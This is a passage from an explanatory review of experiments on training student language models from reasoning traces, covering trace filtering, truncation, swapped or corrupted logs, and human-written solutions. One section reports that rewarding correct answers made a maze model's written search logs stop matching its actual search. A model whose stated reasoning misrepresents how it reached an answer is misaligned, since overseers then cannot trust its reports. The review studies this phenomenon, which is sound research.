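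Li and colleagues also deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace and retrained two of the students. Accuracy fell more with gpt-oss's traces than with R1's, and the students trained on R1's shortened traces improved on a few tests. This suggests that R1 writes more steps that nothing later depends on. But random deletion removes useful deductions along with stray ideas, and it still left R1's traces with more than twice as many steps as gpt-oss's, so the test doesn't show which steps were unnecessary.

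### Dropping the traces that branch most

In a more selective test, Li and colleagues ranked R1's whole traces by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively", and dropped those with the highest share. They tested two student models, one of them under two limits on output length, and dropped 10%, 20% or 50% of the traces each time.

Average accuracy rose in all nine cases. The largest gain was 3.6 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B with the 96,000-token limit and a tenth of the traces removed, and the others ranged from 0.8 to 3.1. When the researchers instead dropped the traces with the *lowest* share of such words, accuracy fell in all nine cases. Some of the tests have only 30 problems, so several of these differences could individually be due to chance, but the agreement across all the comparisons is fairly convincing.

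Removing the longest 20% of traces had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Few of the longest traces were also among the most branching. Long traces probably come disproportionately from the hardest problems, so a developer who filters by length loses the examples the student most needs.

Filtering didn't make R1 as good a teacher as gpt-oss. With the 32,000-token limit, the best filtered set brought Qwen2.5-7B to 51.3% and Qwen3-8B to 59.6%, closing at most about two-fifths of the gap to gpt-oss. The remaining traces still contained dead ends because the researchers did not edit individual traces. The result is a reason to avoid teachers and traces that jump from idea to idea, but it doesn't show that a student learns better if it never sees a failed attempt.

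Yunzhen Feng, Julia Kempe and colleagues looked at failed attempts more directly in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). They turned traces from ten reasoning models into graphs and computed

$$\text{failed-step fraction}=\frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If a solver tries five operations on a failed branch and then three on the successful one, the fraction of its steps spent on failure is 0.625. A high fraction predicted a wrong answer better than the length of the trace or the amount of checking did. Hard problems could cause both the failures and the wrong answers, but deleting failed branches from traces and having the models continue from the edited text made the models more accurate. A failed branch apparently keeps influencing a model after the model has abandoned it.

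That experiment changed only the context given to an already trained model. The corresponding training experiment would delete only the failed branches from a reasoning model's traces, then compare students trained on the edited and original traces. Qin and colleagues did this with algorithm logs, but in a reasoning model's trace it is much less clear which steps belong to a failed branch. For example, the failed attempt at 25 + 3 + 4 above may have led the model to look for a way to use the 30. If so, deleting it would remove the source of the next idea from the trace.

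### Cuts that remove too much

The strongest evidence for leaving traces uncut seems at first to come from OpenThoughts, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used cue words such as "wait" and "but wait" to remove what they call self-reflection from 12,000 of the project's traces. A student trained on the edited traces scored 26.3 on average, compared with 51.4 for one trained on the originals. On a 2024 school mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 34% to 5%.

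However, the procedure cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328. Few of the steps in the traces that Li and colleagues labelled were checks or returns, so reflection is unlikely to make up 97% of a trace. The procedure must have removed most of the deductions too. The experiment therefore shows that a student needs far more than a 300-token summary, but it can't separate the effect of removing reflection from the effect of removing everything else.

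Guha and colleagues also tried dropping whole traces that exceeded a length limit. The average score was 42.3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, 39.9 with 4,096, and 34.2 with 2,048. This agrees with the result for R1's longest traces, although the filtered datasets were also smaller, which alone would lower the scores somewhat.

Cutting each trace short can be worse still. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a 9-billion-parameter student to use websites. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, carried out tasks such as finding an order in a shop's records, and wrote some reasoning before each click or keystroke. The student learned from 2,322 successful records and then attempted 381 new tasks:

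| Reasoning in the training records | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters of each block | 31.0% |
| First 250 characters of each block | 26.8% |
| No training at all | 31.0% |

A block of reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters, so the 500-character limit typically cut it off halfway. The student was then trained on actions that followed unfinished thoughts. Lù and Reddy suggest that it learned to break off its own reasoning in the same way, which would explain why training on half the reasoning was worse than training on none. Because the limit cut text regardless of content, the result is evidence against careless editing, but not for or against removing dead ends in particular.

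They also added records of tasks that the teacher had not completed, and the student's success rate fell from 41.5% to 37.0% despite the extra data. A record that ends in failure may contain many wrong turns, but it has no example of a recovery that worked. For written answers, however, Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering out the wrong ones.

The visible trace may also be incomplete before anyone edits it. A student trained on records that Gemini produced with a larger thinking budget completed only 24.4% of tasks. The larger budget didn't make the recorded reasoning any longer. Lù and Reddy suspect that the teacher did more hidden thinking and wrote down only a summary, so the student had less to learn from.

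### Stopping at the first correct answer

In the Countdown trace above, everything from "Let me check" onwards comes after the puzzle is solved. *STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing this part. The students were two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In the main experiment, each student learned from its own traces. It wrote several attempts at 1,000 problems, and the researchers kept correct attempts of medium length.

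A program splits each trace into pieces, or nodes, at line breaks, sentence endings and words such as "But" and "Alternatively". A language model labels each node as exploration, verification, backtracking, clarification or conclusion, and arranges the nodes in a tree in which each one hangs from the node it develops or supports. For the Countdown trace, the tree could look like this:

```
Make 32 from 25, 30, 3, 4
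├─ 25 + 3 = 28, 28 + 4 = 32               exploration
│   └─ the 30 is unused                   verification
├─ start with a multiplication?           exploration
├─ 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32     conclusion   <- cut after this
│   └─ each number appears once           verification
└─ another way: 30 + 3 = 33 ...           exploration
```

The method then keeps everything up to and including the first node that gives the correct answer and deletes the rest. Dead ends before that node stay in, as do wrong answers that the model later corrected. The cut depends only on the order of the nodes; the tree is for analysing the traces.

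The researchers fine-tuned the students on several versions of the traces and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. These are averages over both students and all three tests, with output length relative to the students before this training:

| Training text | Accuracy | Output length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (students as they were) | 71.6% | – |
| Own traces, complete | 76.1% | −9.9% |
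| Own traces, cut after first correct answer | 72.6% | −32.5% |
| Own traces, cut at a random node | 61.9% | −42.1% |
| Final answers without reasoning | 54.7% | −77.6% |
| R1's traces, complete | 33.3% | +78.8% |
| R1's traces, cut after first correct answer | 44.9% | +38.9% |

The cut made the students' answers about a third shorter without clearly reducing accuracy. The apparent 3.5-point advantage of complete traces comes entirely from the test with only 30 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. On the two larger tests, the students trained on cut traces did slightly better. The figures for the small test are also unreliable, because for one student, complete traces are ahead in the paper's table but behind in its text.

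A random cut, by contrast, lowered scores by about ten points compared with no training. As with the web records, where the text was cut mattered more than how much was cut.

Xu and colleagues also examined one trained student's reasoning on medium-difficulty problems. The student reached its first correct answer at about the same depth in the tree as before, but the reasoning after that answer shrank from about 12 nodes to 6. Exploration rose from 23% to 33% of its nodes while verification fell from 31% to 24%, so the student had cut down on checking rather than search.

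The method requires the correct answer, which a model working on a new problem doesn't have. A check that confirms a right answer may therefore be useful to the model even if it looks wasteful to someone who has the answer. To benefit fully from this training, the model has to judge when its answer is good enough to stop. Checking less did little harm on these tests, where the student models were already right most of the time, but it could do more harm on problems where a model's first answer is usually wrong.

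The last two rows of the table bear most directly on learning from another model. Fine-tuning on R1's traces for the same problems made the students much worse. Cutting those traces helped, but the students still did far worse than before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues blame the mismatch between R1's style and the students' own, which they say the students couldn't adapt to with so few examples. Another possible cause is that the researchers limited training texts to 8,192 tokens. This may have removed the endings of many of R1's traces, leaving the students little chance to learn when to stop.

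### Deleting words instead of steps

It is also possible to keep every step and shorten the wording. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, delete one token at a time, and each time choose the token whose absence does the least damage:

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_{i\in K}\;\log P\left(R_{K\setminus\{i\}},\,A\mid Q\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, $K$ is the set of remaining reasoning tokens, and $R_{K\setminus\{i\}}$ is the remaining reasoning without token $i$. A language model computes the probability. The procedure deletes token $i^{*}$ and repeats until the reasoning is short enough.

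Student models trained on these shortened texts did better than those trained on texts cut to the same length by four other deletion methods, including one that treats all tokens as equally important. In school word problems, the procedure mostly kept equations and symbols and removed pronouns and other references. From "Let me check: 30 − 25 = 5", it would probably keep the equation and delete "Let me check".

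One of the methods it beat, TokenSkip, has had mixed results. Training on TokenSkip's shortened texts was better than no training for the older and weaker students that Singh and Hakkani-Tür used. But when Xu and colleagues applied the same method to their students' traces, average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 38.7%, and the students' answers became longer. This may be because their students could already reason at length, and practising on broken text damaged that ability.

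### Small students that can't stop

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, found that long traces make small students repeat themselves. They compared students trained on 1,000 questions paired with traces from either Gemini or R1, whose traces were much longer. The smaller the student, the more of its wrong answers were long and repetitive, and R1's traces made this worse. When a student with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on R1's traces, repetition accounted for more than 60% of its wrong answers. One of those answers contains the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times. The two sets of traces also differ in style, so length may not be the only cause.

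Another small model, distilled from R1 with far more data, was asked to find a + b, given that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b. Both a and b are 0. The model generated the false claim that a must be negative and b positive, failed to find values for them, and repeated the same paragraph until it ran out of space. Its trace looks like a search, with doubts and fresh starts, but each fresh start repeats the same mistake.

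Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to how the training loss treats the end of a text. The end marker appears once in a trace of perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the loss gives it no more weight than any other token. At the points where a loop started again, the end marker was among the five most probable next tokens in 87.5% of cases. Raising its probability shortened answers by up to half without reducing accuracy. Some of the excess is therefore a failure to stop, which a developer can reduce without changing the training data.

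Shortening the data may even be the wrong remedy for a stronger student. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, had a model rewrite the reasoning in about 22,600 Polish examples while keeping the questions and answers the same. They trained one student with 8 billion parameters and another with 11 billion, then tested both on similar problems:

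| Reasoning in the training examples | 8B student | 11B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 31.6% | 62.4% |
| Summarised (about 400 tokens) | 35.2% | 52.9% |
| Original (about 2,600 tokens) | 37.4% | 67.1% |
| Lengthened (about 9,900 tokens) | 30.9% | 70.1% |

The larger student scored 14 points lower when trained on summaries instead of the original reasoning, while the smaller one scored only about 2 points lower. Lengthening the reasoning lowered the smaller student's score and raised the larger one's, but the added text was padding and contained no extra dead ends to learn from. The two students came from different model families, and the larger one solved about twice as many problems before any training, so prior skill may explain the difference better than size does.

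Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 did about 5 points worse with R1's traces than with gpt-oss's at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger student didn't reduce the harm from R1's tendency to jump between ideas. Llama3.1-8B, which is only slightly larger than the smaller Qwen2.5 model, did 21 points worse. For a weak student, the choice of teacher can evidently matter much more than any filter the researchers tried. A teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to that choice. For example, Guha and colleagues got better students from a 32-billion-parameter model called QwQ than from R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests.

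## Do models learn from what a trace says or only from its form?

Deleting part of a trace changes its length as well as its content. A cleaner test is to keep the length and format but make the content false or irrelevant. If a student learns just as much from the altered traces, developers have little reason to collect records of real searches.

### A search log from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran an extreme version of this test. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on 30-by-30 grids. Each training example contained a maze, the log of an A\* search in the format that Lehnert and colleagues used, and the path the search found.

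They also wrote a checker that replays a model's log line by line. It tracks which squares the search has listed and explored, and rejects the whole log, even one with hundreds of lines, at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or a square that isn't on the list. It also rejects a log if the path that follows isn't the one the log leads to.

The first model solved 79.9% of mazes without loops, the kind it had trained on, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid log. A second model, trained and tested on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had valid logs. The share of correct paths with valid logs fell as mazes got harder. One model trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid logs. When A\* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16.2%, and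 barely half of its correct paths had valid logs.

The researchers then shuffled the logs among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but got the log of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each model solved:

| Training mazes | Log before the path | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Caves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
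| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Another maze's | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 19.9 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Another maze's | 89.1 | 29.0 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes and much better on grids with random walls. The random-wall result held when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights.

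A log from another maze contains no information about the right path, so a model trained on such logs does best by ignoring them and working from the maze itself. The experiment shows that a model can solve these mazes without a true log, but a model trained on true logs may still use them. The random-wall model trained on correct logs also made more format errors. Across all the test sets, 31% of its responses broke the log's format somewhere, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped logs. Such errors can do more harm to a model that relies on its log.

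Results from mixed training sets fit this explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the logs in a smaller training set, accuracy on loop-free mazes was 60% to 65%, lower than when all the logs were correct or all were swapped. In a mixture, the model can't distinguish the logs worth relying on from the rest. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in traces.

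Irrelevant logs helped a lot compared with no log at all, likely in part because any maze's log contains many examples of which squares are next to each other. A model trained from scratch has to learn even that. There is no baseline without logs for the random-wall grids, where the swapped logs did best.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in a more graded way. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a pretrained model, and their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview. They fine-tuned the student on about 4,600 traces and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems:

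| Training traces | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of steps taken from other problems | 63.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
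| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The table supports the claim about structure better than the claim about content. Training on correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points. Using traces with wrong answers, missing keywords or 70% of the digits randomized removed between a third and nearly half of that gain in each case. Replacing a third of the steps reduced accuracy less than any of these changes.

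The result for digits also has a simple explanation. If 70% of digits are replaced by random ones, a replacement still matches the original a tenth of the time, so the chance of seeing the right digit is

$$0.3 + 0.7\times 0.1 = 0.37$$

Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the right one is still by far the most probable wherever the student can work out what it should be. The student can therefore learn from the traces much as it would from noisy data. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the student learns to write nonsense. The facts in a trace can thus be wrong most of the time, as long as the errors vary.

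Changing the order of the steps visibly affected the students' writing. Students trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems introduced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Deleting all the steps left a clean solution, and training on it was worse than no training. Li, Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that students need to see errors and dead ends. But the deletion also removed all the other reasoning and made the student's responses much shorter, so it has the same weakness as the drastic cuts Guha and colleagues tested.

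### The argument against calling it thinking

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the researchers who ran the maze experiments, asks other researchers to stop describing these texts as reasoning or thinking. It points out that the reward in training usually depends on the answer, so nothing forces the text before it to be sound. DeepSeek's R1 writes pages of this text even for small problems. Hardly anyone can verify those pages, so readers notice familiar phrases and assume that the rest makes sense.

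R1's developers drew attention to an "aha" in one of its traces. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person who says "aha" may have just had an insight, but when a model writes it, the only change for its next step is one more token in the input. They also reject trace length as a measure of effort. A model trained on mazes was tested on 100 grids with no maze in them, all of which A\* could solve with almost no work. The model solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

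They propose instead seeing the text as something the model adds to its own prompt because it makes a right answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a reader. They would rather check answers directly and let developers train for accuracy, even if the text stops looking like language. They don't claim that traces are always meaningless, and some passages may well describe real reasoning, but they think readers can't count on it.

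The maze models provide some support for this. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the random-wall model further with rewards for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But on loop-free mazes, accuracy rose by about ten points and nearly all the correct paths still had valid logs. Rewarding correct answers can evidently lead to logs that no longer match the search, but it doesn't always do so.

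The argument about "aha" applies too broadly, though. In the Countdown solution, the 8 in "5 + 3 = 8" is also just one more token in the input, but a model that goes on to write "8 × 4 = 32" may well depend on it. Whether a token matters depends on what the model computes from it. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite the results on corrupted digits as support, but the damage from shuffled steps in the same study is evidence against their view.

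### Pretrained models and longer problems

A network that starts from random weights differs a great deal from a pretrained language model, which already knows some arithmetic and how an argument goes. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their test on a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, with logs of loop-free mazes written out in English:

| Log before the path | Loop-free | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
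| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Another maze's | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They consider this broadly consistent with their earlier results, because training on swapped logs raised the model from 1.3% to 98.0% on loop-free mazes. But training on paths alone did the same. Swapped logs added essentially nothing over paths alone and hurt performance on caves, while correct logs added 21 points on long corridors. So the most surprising part of the original finding, that an irrelevant log is much better than none, did not hold in these tests.

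A replication on school mathematics, by a team that includes Kambhampati, limits the claim further. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on the artificial word problems used in *Physics of Language Models*. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 of one organ, the marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The trace works out 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, then 21 × 16 = 14 organs in all. (The arithmetic starts again from 0 at 23, which keeps the numbers small.)

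The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. Always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 81.7% is less impressive when compared with the result of the model that wrote no trace, and it comes mostly from short problems. With another problem's traces, the model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond its training range, it did hardly better than always answering 0.

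Puduppully and colleagues suggest that content matters here, though it didn't in the mazes, because a longer word problem requires more steps in a row. An unfamiliar kind of maze has a different layout but doesn't necessarily require more steps. A network of fixed depth can do only a limited number of successive steps before it writes a token. Irrelevant tokens may let it do more separate calculations in parallel, but they can't carry the result of one step to the next. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares the same two explanations, useful content and extra computation, and favors useful content.

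The two tests also replaced different things. The maze test swapped the logs but kept the path after each one, which is a clean solution with dozens of steps. In the word problems, the trace is the clean solution and only a single number follows it, so swapping the trace removes every true step the model could have learned from.

Questions that need only a quick lookup are at the other extreme. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small pretrained models on questions about short texts, always with the right answer but sometimes with a deliberately wrong trace. Wrong traces didn't consistently lower accuracy. One question was where a man worked while he was also employed at a university. A model trained on wrong traces cited a job he had held years earlier, then correctly named a museum. But a model trained without any traces also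 named the museum, so this question didn't require a trace.

A model trained on correct traces can still produce invalid ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained such a model, and on word problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its right answers came with an invalid trace. Of these 750 traces, nearly half had broken formatting, 234 used a wrong quantity that happened to have or produce the right value, and 119 later multiplied a wrong value by zero. A checker should reject such traces, but much of the calculation in them may be sound and useful to the model.

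### What has to be real

The facts in the traces have to be right often enough for the student to pick them out, and how often depends on the task. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on Countdown traces that followed the rules but missed the target. The models went from solving almost no puzzles to solving 16% to 21%, so they learned something from the failed attempts. They solved 34% to 38% when trained on traces that reached the target.

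Models learn poorly by imitation when every training example contains errors. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put realistic mistakes into school mathematics solutions, their final answers, or both, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on them. With two attempts per problem, accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of which data the model had been fine-tuned on.

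When this reward training followed, the form of the examples was enough to improve the model. Misra and colleagues started one model with eight three-line examples of false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and it reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for the same reward training without any examples. Eight *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. False sums can hardly teach arithmetic better than correct ones, so this difference suggests how much the results vary by chance. The grader accepted answers only in an exact format, so the examples probably helped by showing the model where to put its answer, and the reward then taught it the mathematics.

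Surface wording also gets its effect from convention. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in one model's training data, and that starting a response with it prompted the model to reason. After the researchers edited the data, a different phrase that described no way of reasoning worked about as well. Apparent planning can be a copied habit too. Puduppully and colleagues' model almost never calculated a quantity that the question didn't need. But when they trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps.

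Order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones, but not every part of a trace has to be in order. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 10% of sentences in each training trace, and the model did as well as one trained on correct traces, even on problems with 23 operations. Those opening sentences often copy a number from the problem, which the model can look up again. Scrambling the first 30% cut accuracy on 20-operation problems from 83.3% to 43.5%, which was still far better than with no trace. For pretrained models, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the middle of a trace is the easiest part to replace, while the beginning and end matter more for predicting the answer.

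There is much less evidence on branching. Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled traces, which left failed attempts and returns in places where they no longer made sense, and deleted steps, which removed good ones along with bad ones. A direct test would keep the successful steps and replace only the dead ends, either with dead ends from other problems or with plausible invented ones of the same length. If students did equally well with the invented ones, developers could add artificial wrong turns to clean solutions and wouldn't need to record real ones.

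## Does people's own written thinking make good training data?

The wrong turns in the training texts so far came from search programs, language models or researchers who damaged a text on purpose. A developer can also ask good solvers to write down the real wrong turns they take. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with former math contest competitors, and the models trained on the competitors' writing did badly.

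By then the volunteers were students, professors and engineers. They solved 50 problems from an online forum for contest mathematics, such as finding all whole numbers with x² + 2y² = z². They described their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would, and the researchers told them not to copy the style of reasoning models such as R1. The solutions then went through three revisions. The second version had headings for the stages of the search, such as "But wait..." where the solver hit a mistake or an obstacle. The third added a stage near the start where the solver tries special cases, as a teacher might suggest. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

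Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version separately. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 50 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same Qwen family, wrote for the same problems. They tested each student on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each. The table shows how often a single attempt was right, and how often the most common of the 64 answers was right:

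| Training text (50 solutions) | Average tokens | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, wrong turns marked | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, special cases added | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, in order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| QwQ's traces | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

By majority vote, the model trained on QwQ's traces solved 86 of the 256 problems, and the models trained on the four versions of the human accounts solved between 28 and 39. Those four scores are too close to rank, but marking the wrong turns clearly didn't make the human accounts competitive with QwQ's traces. The same model without fine-tuning, given 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt, got 5.4% on a single attempt. That is the closest thing to an untrained baseline, so training on the human accounts seems to have achieved almost nothing.

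Voting helped the human-trained models a lot. With the first version, the most common answer was right nearly three times as often as a single attempt. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model that doesn't reason at length, only from 11.7% to 16.1%. A rare right answer can win a vote only if the wrong answers are scattered, so many of the human-trained models' failures were probably slips or muddled attempts rather than a consistent misconception.

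### Adding doubts to finished solutions

People's time is expensive, so Du and colleagues also tried to get the same kind of text from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They prompted it to think like a person, doubt itself and leave its mistakes in. They kept only responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens that had the right answer. This gave 2,499 training examples, or 4,953 when the prompt also included 20 of QwQ's traces. The students got 12.3% and 11.5% on a single attempt, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model.

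Next they had the chat model edit the 4,953 solutions. Two prompts asked it to add moments of self-checking, and the students trained on those versions scored 12.1% and 12.4%. A third prompt supplied a wrong solution to the same problem and asked the model to work three to six of its mistakes into the right one, each followed by a natural-sounding correction. That student scored 11.1%. Adding artificial wrong turns therefore didn't make these solutions better training data, though they didn't compare artificial wrong turns with real ones in otherwise identical text.

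When the chat model revised the fourth version of the human accounts, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4.5% to 7.8% with one prompt and to 10.0% with another. Although instructed to keep the original content and add self-checks, the model shortened the solutions, from 3,171 tokens to 1,367 with the second prompt. The benefit probably came from tidier and more uniform wording, since the edits removed much of the volunteers' detail.

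QwQ's traces, by contrast, still worked when they were wrong or altered. A student trained on fifty traces with wrong final answers got 21.2%, slightly more than the 19.3% from correct ones. Removing the ten most frequent phrases like "but wait" hardly changed accuracy, leaving it at 18.7%, and adding "But wait" had made no difference when the volunteers did it. Five traces for each of ten problems worked as well as one for each of fifty, and traces of about 6,000 tokens brought accuracy to 23.3%.

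### Why did the human accounts teach so little?

Fifty examples can be enough, since training on only 20 of QwQ's traces brought the student to 17.1%. But the traces did much less for smaller models. After training on up to 50 of them, Qwen2.5-7B stayed below the 72-billion-parameter model and Qwen2.5-14B only just passed it. Such brief training seems to bring out a way of working that the 32-billion-parameter model already had. Training on the human accounts didn't bring it out, but that doesn't show what a model could learn from tens of thousands of them.

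The training settings may also have favoured QwQ. Du and colleagues tested several learning rates, which control how far each update changes the model, on QwQ's traces and then used the best one everywhere. The model trained on QwQ's traces did far worse at other rates, scoring 6.5% with a rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower. Human text might need a different rate, so some of the gap could be due to tuning.

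Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions are harder to learn from because several people wrote them, each in their own style, while a model's traces are all written in a similar style. The gains from editing fit this explanation, but they would also fit any other in which a model's wording is easier to learn from. Training on fifty solutions by a single person would be a better test.

They also noticed that the volunteers had usually solved the problem before they wrote their explanation. A model might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that the third equals them, before concluding that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows the answer tends to state it first and justify it afterwards. The fourth version was meant to fix this but didn't help. However, rearranging an explanation can't recover failed attempts that the solver has forgotten or thought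 too silly to mention, and a plausible order of discovery may not be the real one.

*UI-TARS* (2025), which describes a model that operates computer screens, identifies the same danger in a different kind of record. An annotator who knows which button the user pressed may write a thought to fit it. To prevent this, an early version of the model wrote several thoughts, each with an action, without seeing the recorded action, and a thought that led to the right action was kept. This avoids working backwards from the answer, but it means the model writes the thoughts instead of a person.

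### Wrong answers in a familiar style

The remaining explanation is that human writing differs too much from what the student would write. Chandra and colleagues tested this on larger sets of human solutions to school mathematics, competition mathematics and Python programming tasks. Most of those solutions leave out the search, so the tests examine the effect of who wrote the text, not of whether it includes a search.

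The teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The researchers sorted them by final answer and fine-tuned students on right or wrong ones. They also had the teacher paraphrase human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Student | Human | Human, paraphrased | Model, wrong answers | Model, right answers |
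| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | – | 59 | 58 |
| Competition mathematics | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Competition mathematics | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 37 | 32 | 34 |
| Python | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Python | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 45 | 43 | 49 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 46 | 45 | 47 |

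In every row, a model's wrong answers were better training data than people's right ones. On competition mathematics, training on the human solutions brought Gemma-2-2B to only 17%, which it could already reach without that training when given four examples in its prompt. Each figure is the highest test accuracy at any point in training, so all the students' scores are slightly inflated.

A solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. One of these four counts the ways to choose four courses from six when English and at least one of the two mathematics courses are required. It finds three programs with both mathematics courses, then twice chooses "another math course" from three options, although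 only one mathematics course is left, and still reaches the correct total of nine.

Soundness does matter when the style stays the same. The researchers had the teacher write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its solutions that reached the right answer. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 23% with none of the flawed solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the training data, 14% at half and 8% when they made up all of it. Mixtures with up to a quarter flawed solutions still trained the model as well as the human solutions did.

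Before training, the student's loss was 0.86 per token on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on all the model-written sets, including the nonsense. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that human text is further from the student's own writing and therefore harder to learn from. But the nonsense was just as close and taught the student nothing useful, so closeness alone can't be enough. The paraphrases also fit this explanation poorly. They raised accuracy by 3 to 18 points, yet on competition mathematics they lowered perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, only from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 in loss per token. Either a small change in closeness has a large effect, or the paraphrases help in another way, for example by spelling out steps the human writer skipped.

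In the comparison of R1 and gpt-oss, too, a low loss did not reliably indicate a good teacher. Closeness to the student's own output probably matters most when training is short or the student is weak.

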